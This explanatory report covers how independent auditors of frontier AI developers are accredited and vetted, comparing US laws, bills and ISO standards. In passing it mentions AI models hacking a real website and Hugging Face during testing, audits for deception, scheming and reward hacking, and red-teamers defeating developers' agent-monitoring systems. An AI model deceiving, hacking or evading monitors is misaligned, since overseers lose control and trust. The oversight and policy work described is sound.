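# Accrediting and Vetting Independent AI Auditors: Credentials, Security and Foreign Ties

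## What AI auditors do and what they are allowed to see

An AI auditor is an outside person or firm that checks the systems, practices or claims of an AI developer, the auditee, against stated criteria. Demand for audits centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter definition, under which an outsider uses deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards.

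Developers are hiring these auditors now, but no official body appears to have approved any of them for frontier work. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge comes from the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but others without that commercial interest describe the same gap. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*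 (2026), proposed in late September that the US government create a formal accreditation process for AI auditors, which suggests that none exists. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in the same month that the field has no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Four jobs under one name

People use the word "audit" for at least four jobs, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

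Capability testing examines what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. METR, a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside tests the company arranged for GPT-5, which covered long unsupervised work, deception, planning for biology experiments and offensive hacking, and included a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, neither of which can be hired. Capability testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI reported that a model broke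 into a real website during an exercise run by Irregular, a firm that measures models' hacking skill. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the public internet, and the exercise's fictional target shared its name with the real site.

A review of safety practices examines the company rather than the model. The reviewer reads the developer's argument that its risks are under control and looks for flaws in the reasoning. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic's risk reports, beginning in October 2025 with a review of a report on sabotage by AI models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will begin a similar review at OpenAI in December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests of its own models capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (gaming the score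 instead of doing the task).

Security checks take two forms. The conventional one is the SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over its systems and data. Schellman carries out such examinations, and Desai points to a new offering that pairs SOC 2 with a certification called AIUC-1, which adds quarterly technical testing of AI agents. The other form is red-teaming, in which a company invites outsiders to attack its systems. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and METR published the result in March 2026. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A SOC 2 examiner would not normally look for such weaknesses,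 but would cover routine controls that a METR red-teamer would not normally check, such as whether the company removes the accounts of staff who leave.

Auditors may also check whether a company has complied with a law. Three US states have laid the groundwork for audits of frontier models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and the Coalition expects the auditors to work much as financial accounting firms do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys further schemes from legislators, the executive branch and industry. The clearest working example so far is outside frontier AI. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a rule that employers may use automated hiring tools only after an independent bias audit, and firms such as BABL AI sell those audits. A clean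 compliance report means that the company did what the statute requires, so a company with a dangerous model can pass if the statute requires only a published safety plan.

METR does three of these four jobs, so a buyer who hears that METR "audited" a developer still has to ask what METR did. Audits also vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade it. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. They place the best current practice at this level. AAL-2 covers the whole company and relies less on its word. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, which gives buyers reason to doubt any promise of "full assurance".

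### What a credential tells a buyer

Several kinds of official approval could help identify qualified firms, but sellers tend to blur the differences between these approvals. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead could hold all four common kinds.

| Credential | What it means for the water laboratory | What the customer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An authorised body has examined the laboratory and formally found it competent and impartial for a defined kind of work, such as measuring lead | Whether it can do anything else, such as finding bacteria |
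| Certification | An auditor has stated that a person, product or management system meets a standard; here, that the laboratory's system for managing quality does | Whether its lead readings are right |
| Registration | The laboratory's name is on an official list | Whether anyone tested its competence first; some lists ask only for a form and a fee |
| Licensing | The law forbids the work without permission, and the laboratory has permission | How far it exceeds the legal minimum |

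Auditors certify companies, and accreditation bodies approve the auditors. Ordinary writing often confuses the two terms. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, compares AI auditors with the financial auditors whom an independent board "accredits". Strictly speaking, states license American accountants, and firms that audit listed companies register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board then inspects the firms' work, which matters more to investors than the registration does.

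For someone buying an AI audit, the scope of a credential matters more than its name. A firm could hold a genuine accreditation for certifying management systems and employ nobody who can tell whether a model is hiding its capabilities. When a firm advertises "accredited" AI assurance, the buyer should ask who accredited it and for which of the four jobs. Once an auditor has something worth stealing, its ability to keep secrets also becomes important. None of the credentials in the table guarantees that ability by name alone, because it depends on what the examiners checked.

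### What an auditor may receive

The least sensitive material is the published documents and released products that anyone can get. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on this material, though it rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether the company softened a bad result.

Query access before release lets an auditor test a model while the developer can still change it. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has black-box access. White-box access means inspecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its internal activity. Many arrangements fall between the two. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it let several organisations read a model's raw reasoning, where signs of scheming or deliberate underperformance may show. Testing shortly before release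 can still be too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this year's incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Model versions with safeguards removed are more sensitive. A public model may refuse to discuss how to grow a virus, and testers learn little from the refusal about what the model can do. OpenAI therefore let testers in cybersecurity and biosafety use models with and without protections, and it gave subject experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. Anyone who stole a tester's access to such a model would get the capabilities that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

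Auditors may also see internal risk reports and the records behind them. For its October 2025 review, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions from Anthropic, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is more specific about what METR received for Anthropic's February 2026 report: a version with five passages left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

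In the autumn of 2026 both companies went further by bringing auditors inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, puts the METR team at six people and adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what they may use, depending on the assessment, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. METR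 gets records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo is sending six people for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

The extent of this access is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the participants, agrees, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It describes having access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI decides whether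 Transluce gets more access, and also screens and approves the staff Transluce sends. A buyer comparing audit reports should therefore check the terms of access before reading the findings, since "embedded" can describe very different arrangements.

Security findings are even more sensitive, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses shows an attacker how to break in. Auditors sometimes help write these lists rather than receiving them from the developer, as METR did in the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor who finds a weakness knows about it before the developer has had time to fix it.

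The weights are the most sensitive item, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement or monitoring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor might need the weights, along with internal evaluations and incident reports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced giving an auditor a copy of a closed model's weights to take away. OpenAI's 2025 account of what it shares includes no such transfer, and under the Transluce agreement the work happens on OpenAI's premises with devices OpenAI supplies. Inspecting a model's internals in the developer's building, as Goodfire's researchers will, is much less risky than holding a copy of the weights, and most questions about internals do not seem to require a copy.

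### Why auditors need secrets, and who else wants them

An auditor restricted to public material can mostly just repeat what the developer has chosen to publish. Some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release, and many depend on procedures that no outsider can observe, such as whether the monitoring covers every model in use. Publishing all of this information would create other problems. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So a few outsiders see the evidence, and everyone else has to rely on their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. At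 OpenAI, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Because readers cannot check the evidence themselves, an auditor's competence and independence matter more here than in a field where anyone can repeat the test.

The same arrangement makes the auditor a target. Thieves who want confidential material from several developers may find it easier to rob one small organisation that works for all of them than to attack each developer separately. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all collaborated with METR on a single risk study in 2026. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's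 expense, and ran up $600,000 in usage that nobody noticed for weeks. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers methodically probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has since increased its spending on security.

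## US laws and commitments on who may audit an AI developer

No US law now in force specifies who may audit a frontier AI developer. Illinois and California passed laws on the subject in 2026, but their main provisions take effect in 2028 and 2029, so an auditor who starts work at a leading AI company this winter needs only the client's approval.

The laws, bills and commitments differ a good deal, so this section compares them on five points: who may audit, whether anyone tests the auditor's competence, how independent the auditor must be, what security it must have, and whether anyone checks it for foreign ties. Lawmakers have written most about independence, nearly always meaning independence from the developer or the AI industry. They have written less about competence and very little about whether an auditor can protect confidential information. The audit provisions of the three enacted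 laws that regulate auditors do not mention foreign ties.

### Illinois orders the audit and lets the developer choose the auditor

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden, explains that California and New York already had similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither of those laws requires an outside audit.

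The Illinois law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first crossing those thresholds, whichever is later, these companies must hire a third party every year to check whether they have met their duties under the law. Those duties include publishing and following a safety framework and issuing a report with each new model.

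The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It does not define the term or designate an official body to decide who meets the requirement. Read literally, the clause covers the people a firm has worked with in the past, not the people it will assign to this audit, although the finished report must list the staff who took part. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This requirement is easier to apply to a review of internal controls than to an assessment of a model's dangers because, as Krywko reported, nobody has yet settled what a rigorous AI audit involves.

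In practice, then, the developer decides whether its auditor is competent, although the Attorney General, who alone enforces the law, might dispute the choice afterwards. A developer that fails to get the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and an audit by a plainly unqualified firm might count as no audit. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to developers, not auditors. An auditor that did poor work would risk its reputation and perhaps a claim from its client.

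The rules on independence are firmer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have. No rule expressly bars auditors from auditing a framework they helped write, or from taking a job with the developer right after signing the report. The state sets no minimum security standard and leaves developers to impose their own protocols.

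### California's registry and its designated experts

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026 that their authors had planned as a pair. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

AB 1405, as enacted (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registration is therefore a kind of licence, but it requires no examination.

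To register, an auditor submits its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The auditor may black out trade secrets. The agency then publishes the information and issues the auditor a number. The law does not require officials to verify the information, interview the auditor's staff, inspect its computer systems or find out who owns it. Unless the agency adds requirements by regulation, a firm controlled by a foreign government could register by answering truthfully.

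The more demanding parts of AB 1405 apply after registration. An auditor must staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills, including any specialist ones. It may not take the job if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not evaluate its own work. It also may not assign anyone who held a relevant post at the auditee in the previous 12 months. Its report must state the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the access it received, which would help readers judge how thorough the audit was. The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, so a real test of auditors' competence could come later. For now, enforcement depends mostly on complaints. The agency may investigate once someone reports a violation, and a violation is grounds for removal.

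Legislators loosened two of the rules before passing the bill. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, and from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final text bans such jobs only during the audit and drops the confidentiality rule. A registered auditor must also keep the documents that support its findings for at least ten years. In an audit of a frontier developer, those could include internal risk reports or test results from unreleased models. California will therefore require auditors to keep sensitive material without setting any standard for protecting it, and this duty is hard to reconcile with Illinois's permission for developers to restrict copying.

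Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and staffing if they follow the accountancy profession's own standards. Those standards require professional competence, but it is much less certain whether they would stop a firm with strong accountants and no machine-learning staff from auditing a frontier developer. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against these accountants and firms.

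AB 1405 also covers less than its title suggests, because it applies only to audits of controls or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or a test of whether a model can help make a virus, would probably fall outside it if the developer commissioned them voluntarily. The law also doesn't require anyone to have an audit. As of 1 July 2026, California had enacted no AI auditing requirement despite several attempts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law required an annual audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

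SB 813 comes closer to testing competence. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let officials verify the application. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is neither controlled by nor operationally dependent on the company it assesses. It must also consider how the applicant handles conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings.

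SB 813 is also the only one of the three enacted laws that mentions the auditor's own cybersecurity. The agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to suspend an IVO. The criteria for designating an IVO do not include cybersecurity, so unless officials add it, an IVO could be designated without showing that its systems are secure and lose its designation after a breach. An IVO must report each year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. These reports might reveal foreign money, but the law does not require the agency to look for it.

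No developer has to use an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as a voluntary framework. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the original bill offered a stronger incentive. In injury lawsuits, a developer with a certified model would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard only as relevant evidence. The change removes the danger that a lenient auditor could sell legal protection, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for a designated auditor when an undesignated one costs less.

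Some published summaries of SB 813 still describe a special commission that is not in the final law, so a buyer should check which version a summary covers. As late as June, the bill would have created the commission to write two tiers of safety standards.

### Proposals in Congress, New York and Virginia

The most demanding proposal is in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would require two kinds of audit, with different rules on who may perform them. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire a third party each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. This auditor would not need a licence, and the conditions it must meet are almost word for word those of Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion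 in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, which is harder than checking whether they follow their own frameworks.

An applicant for that licence would send a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out the applicant's benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check fixes, its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone involved. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could take advice from expert panels. This is the fullest test of competence in any of the US texts, but the examiners would be judging a written plan, as the bill does not require a trial assessment.

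A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a claimant proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Courts would rarely get to judge a careless auditor, so the main protection against careless auditing would be the official who grants and revokes licences.

The bill requires applicants to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, and it tells the Commerce Department to write rules on disclosing funding and revenue. An auditor could meet these requirements while depending on a foreign government for its money. The verification sections contain no terms on foreign ownership or control. Subcontractors take on the IVO's obligations, so they would face no such terms either. The omission is odd because the bill would require a privately held developer to name everyone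 who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years, but would not require the same of the auditor who will read the developer's secrets.

The bill would require the Commerce Department to set up a secure way to receive assessment reports, and would let developers impose reasonable security protocols on IVOs. But it sets no minimum security standard for an IVO's own systems, where the IVO would have to keep unredacted reports and the evidence behind them for at least five years.

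Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had earlier released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026) dates the release to 4 June and lists a licence requirement for IVOs. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued the licences and set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a licensed IVO twice a year, both to audit its compliance and to judge its safeguards. The July bill no longer requires a licensed auditor for compliance audits, and only the very largest companies need an IVO. The committee's summary of the draft includes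 no security or foreign-ownership condition for auditors. The draft does show concern about foreign rivals, but the concern is with their models rather than with auditing firms. The Center's duties include evaluating AI systems developed by "a foreign competitor" and looking for malign foreign activity that comes with adopting them.

Neither text is law. Both belong to the 119th Congress, which ends in early January 2027. A bill that has not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

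New York's proposal is the only state measure covered here that would make accreditation a condition of auditing a frontier developer. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on 15 May 2026, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. It has no force unless enacted, so anyone planning around its dates will need to check its progress. The bill would require a "third party verifier" to report each year on whether a large frontier developer has followed its safety framework. The verifier would also examine whether the developer had blacked out more of its published documents than the law allows, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk match what the verifier found.

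Until 2029 a developer could choose any verifier that is not its affiliate, provided neither held a financial stake in the other. By 1 July 2028 the state office that administers New York's frontier AI law would have to write accreditation rules, and from 1 January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work. Accreditation would have two fixed conditions:

- The verifier's staff must have enough expertise, both in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of frontier models.
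- The verifier must be able to deal with conflicts of interest that could undermine its work.

The office could add other requirements to protect the integrity, quality or independence of the work, such as a waiting period before a verifier's former employees may join a frontier developer. It would also have to write rules on revoking accreditation, on the access developers must give, on what reports and public summaries must contain, and on protecting developers' trade secrets and cybersecurity. The rules on trade secrets and cybersecurity could become a security standard for verifiers, though the bill leaves their content to the office. The bill's conditions do not cover foreign ownership. The office could perhaps treat it as a matter of integrity or independence, but a rejected applicant might well challenge that reading. The bill explicitly bans financial stakes only for the years before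 2029. After that, verifiers need only meet the looser condition about handling conflicts of interest, unless the office writes the ban into its rules.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797, published as the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), required the commission to consider whether the state should have a framework for IVOs and, if so, whether to license them and which agency could run the scheme. The report was due on 1 November 2026. The six matters the legislature listed for the commission to weigh include the size of AI risks, the available metrics, other states' practices and the cost, but not the auditor's own security or ownership.

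### The White House accord

The six companies in the White House accord face the nearest deadline, 31 December, and the fewest rules. No court or agency enforces their promise, and each company picks its own auditor without needing anyone else's approval.

Desai is right that the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor, though Desai's firm sells audits and has a commercial interest in the complaint. The Federation of American Scientists, which doesn't sell audits, also wants official accreditation. Without a definition, a company could presumably keep its promise by naming a large accounting firm, a start-up with three employees, or an evaluator who already works on its premises.

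The choices companies make this month may last. Most of the six will probably fall under the Illinois law in 2028 and will then need auditors with "demonstrated competence". The best available evidence of competence will likely be a previous audit of a frontier developer, so a firm that wins a contract now will start ahead of its rivals, even though no outside body has checked its skills, security or owners.

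| Measure | Status and main date | Who may audit | Competence | Independence | Auditor's security | Foreign ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Any third party the developer picks | "Demonstrated competence", but no examiner | No financial interest either way; fee may not depend on result | No state minimum; developer may set rules | No check |
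| California AB 1405 | Law; registry by 1 January 2029 | Anyone who registers | No test; a duty to staff audits competently | No ties that would impair judgement; no auditing of own work | No requirement | No check |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due 1 January 2028; voluntary to use | For the title of IVO, bodies the state designates | State reviews expertise, staff and methods | No control by the client or dependence on it; fee may not depend on result | Lapses count towards suspension | No check; some funding changes reported |
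| New York S. 10373 | Bill (text of May 2026); accreditation compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Developer's choice, then accredited verifiers only | State reviews staff expertise | No financial stake before 2029; then ability to handle conflicts | State office must write rules protecting developers' secrets | No check |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill (text of July 2026); one year after enactment | Any third party the developer picks | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | Developer may set rules | No check |
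| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill (text of July 2026); within a year of the first licence | IVOs with a federal licence | Commerce Department reviews plan and staff | Independence from the AI industry; funding disclosed | No minimum; developer may set narrow rules | No check |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | IVOs with a federal licence | Federal qualifications | Federal conflict rules | None in the California committee's summary | None in the California committee's summary |
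| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study; report due 1 November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Not on the list of topics | Not on the list of topics |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise; auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Company's choice | Undefined | Undefined | None reported | None reported |

### Audits will start before the credentials exist

The dates show how far the demand for audits has outrun any official means of telling a good auditor from a bad one.

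| Date | Audits | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies' deadline for hiring an external auditor | No official US credential for frontier auditors |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois law takes effect, without its audit duty | SB 813 takes effect; California has a year to write its criteria |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's annual audits begin | California's criteria for designating IVOs fall due |
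| 1 July 2028 | First year of Illinois audits under way | New York's accreditation rules fall due, if the bill becomes law |
| 1 January 2029 | Second year of Illinois audits begins | California's registry is open and compulsory; New York admits only accredited verifiers, if the bill becomes law |

Auditors hired under the accord can work for a year before California must publish its criteria for IVOs, and for two years before the state's registry becomes compulsory. The 2028 deadline is for writing the criteria, and SB 813 sets no date for designating the first IVO. Officials will need time to read applications, so the first designation will probably come later. Some auditing may start sooner than the table suggests, since Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins.

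The gap will not fully close in 2029 either. California's registry covers audits of compliance with state law, and auditors must state on its form which California laws they work under, so a firm that audits only under Illinois law apparently would not have to register. Illinois has no list of its own. Under the laws passed so far, the country's only mandatory audits of frontier developers, those required by Illinois, will therefore still require no official credential after every date in the table has passed.

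The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by tying the duty to hire an IVO to licensing instead of a calendar date. The Commerce Department would write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, and the duty would begin a year after the department first licensed an IVO with room for a client. A slow department or a shortage of qualified applicants would postpone audits by IVOs indefinitely. Compliance audits would still go ahead a year after enactment, whether or not any auditor had a licence.

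Politics could also delay state timetables. Illinois acted even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, and the June discussion draft in Congress included a section on "federalization" of state laws about AI model development.

### The dispute over registering auditors before standards exist

According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field has no objective standards for measuring an auditor's quality. On this view, a registry without clear standards encourages uneven audits and breeds distrust.

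The Chamber set out the argument more fully in a letter with TechNet and two other technology trade groups, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacks standard audit procedures, rules of professional conduct, and enough resources for complex work. They wrote that a proper framework would impose consequences for misconduct, require auditors to be independent and protect confidentiality, and give companies, shareholders and courts clear standards for judging audit reports. Many of the companies these groups represent would be paying for the audits, so delay would suit them, but their list of gaps is sensible and most people who want strict audits would agree with it.

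Supporters replied that somebody has to begin. The head of the Transparency Coalition, testifying for AB 1405, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose audited statements businesses already rely on, and called the bill "a good first step". The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, answered the complaint about standards by saying that her registry would work alongside McNerney's SB 813, which would supply them. The committee took the trade groups' letter as a reason to act. It wrote in its analysis that the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what rules had held back audit requirements in California, and that the two bills were an attempt to build one. It also quoted Anthropic's related argument from 2024 that nobody could be sure what AI systems should be tested against, and that the way to learn was to try out a testing regime.

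That answer to the Chamber's objection about the registry is weaker now than it was in July, when the version of SB 813 before the committee would have had a state commission write safety standards for auditors to apply. The Chamber also objected that seven commissioners could not master every field in which people use AI, and the final law dropped the commission and its duty to write those standards. The agency must now consider existing standards when it sets the criteria for IVOs, with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". AB 1405 also lost the confidentiality duty that the Chamber had asked for.

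The Chamber did get more time, since the enacted version of AB 1405 allows two more years than earlier versions, which would have opened the list in January 2027. A bare registry also has uses that the objection does not account for. It gives whistleblowers at audit firms a place to report misconduct and protection from retaliation, and it lets the state remove an auditor from the list. But it cannot help a buyer choose between two registered firms. Buyers could also mistake registration for a state endorsement, because from 2029 every advertisement for a covered audit must display the auditor's registration number, while the statement that registration is not an endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website.

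AB 1405 refers auditors to the International Organization for Standardization, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the accountancy profession for standards that California has not written itself. The agency has until 2029 to see whether those bodies produce standards that suit frontier developers, which will largely determine whether the registry proves premature.

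## Accreditation through international standards, the EU and the UK

AI auditors can already get official accreditation, but only for checking how a company manages its AI. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this accreditation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures a company uses to control its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

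### The chain from accreditor to company

A company that wants a 42001 certificate hires a certification body, which audits the company's management system and issues the certificate. The certification body seeks approval from a national accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies evaluate one another through an international network, so that a certificate issued under one of them should be recognized abroad.

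NABCB, India's accreditation body, publishes the form its assessors use, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The form covers, clause by clause, ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, the older general standard for certification bodies. The applicant names the internal document that meets each requirement, and the assessors mark yes or no and add comments. Accreditors also watch auditors at work. In September 2025, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India as part of a pilot.

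Once accredited, the certification body audits the company in two stages and decides whether to issue the certificate. It does a smaller audit in each of the next two years and repeats the full process in the third.

Certifiers make the case for this arrangement. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, a Canadian certifier, warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, because nobody independent has checked those firms' competence or impartiality. BSI (2025), which is both Britain's national standards body and a seller of certificates, warned of a "wild west" in which hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many of them also develop AI. Both certifiers sell accredited services, so they have an interest in saying this, but buyers have few ways besides accreditation to tell a careful certifier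 from one that sells certificates to anyone who pays.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

The standard sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work connected with AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
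- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years, under a more experienced auditor

Team leaders need more practice, including work supervised by someone who has conducted at least three 42001 audits. Few people had that experience in 2025, so three information security audits can count instead for up to two years after that year.

Some knowledge requirements apply to the audit team as a whole. Between them, its members must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and risk assessment, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The certification body decides how deep that knowledge must go, and the accreditor checks that the body has set criteria and applies them. Two accredited certifiers can therefore differ a good deal in technical skill. A year of AI-related work may be enough to judge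 whether a company keeps its risk assessments up to date, but it is little preparation for judging whether a frontier developer's monitoring would catch a model that deceives its users.

The rules on independence are stricter than those in the US laws. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not recommend specific solutions. It therefore could not sell a developer advice on fixing weaknesses it found in the developer's AI management. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". Staff who have advised a client on its management system normally have to wait two years before auditing that client. The certifier may not outsource any of the work to another firm, though it may contract individual auditors.

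Certifiers must also carry insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' revenue, which could be a heavy burden for a small specialist firm with a client as large as Google.

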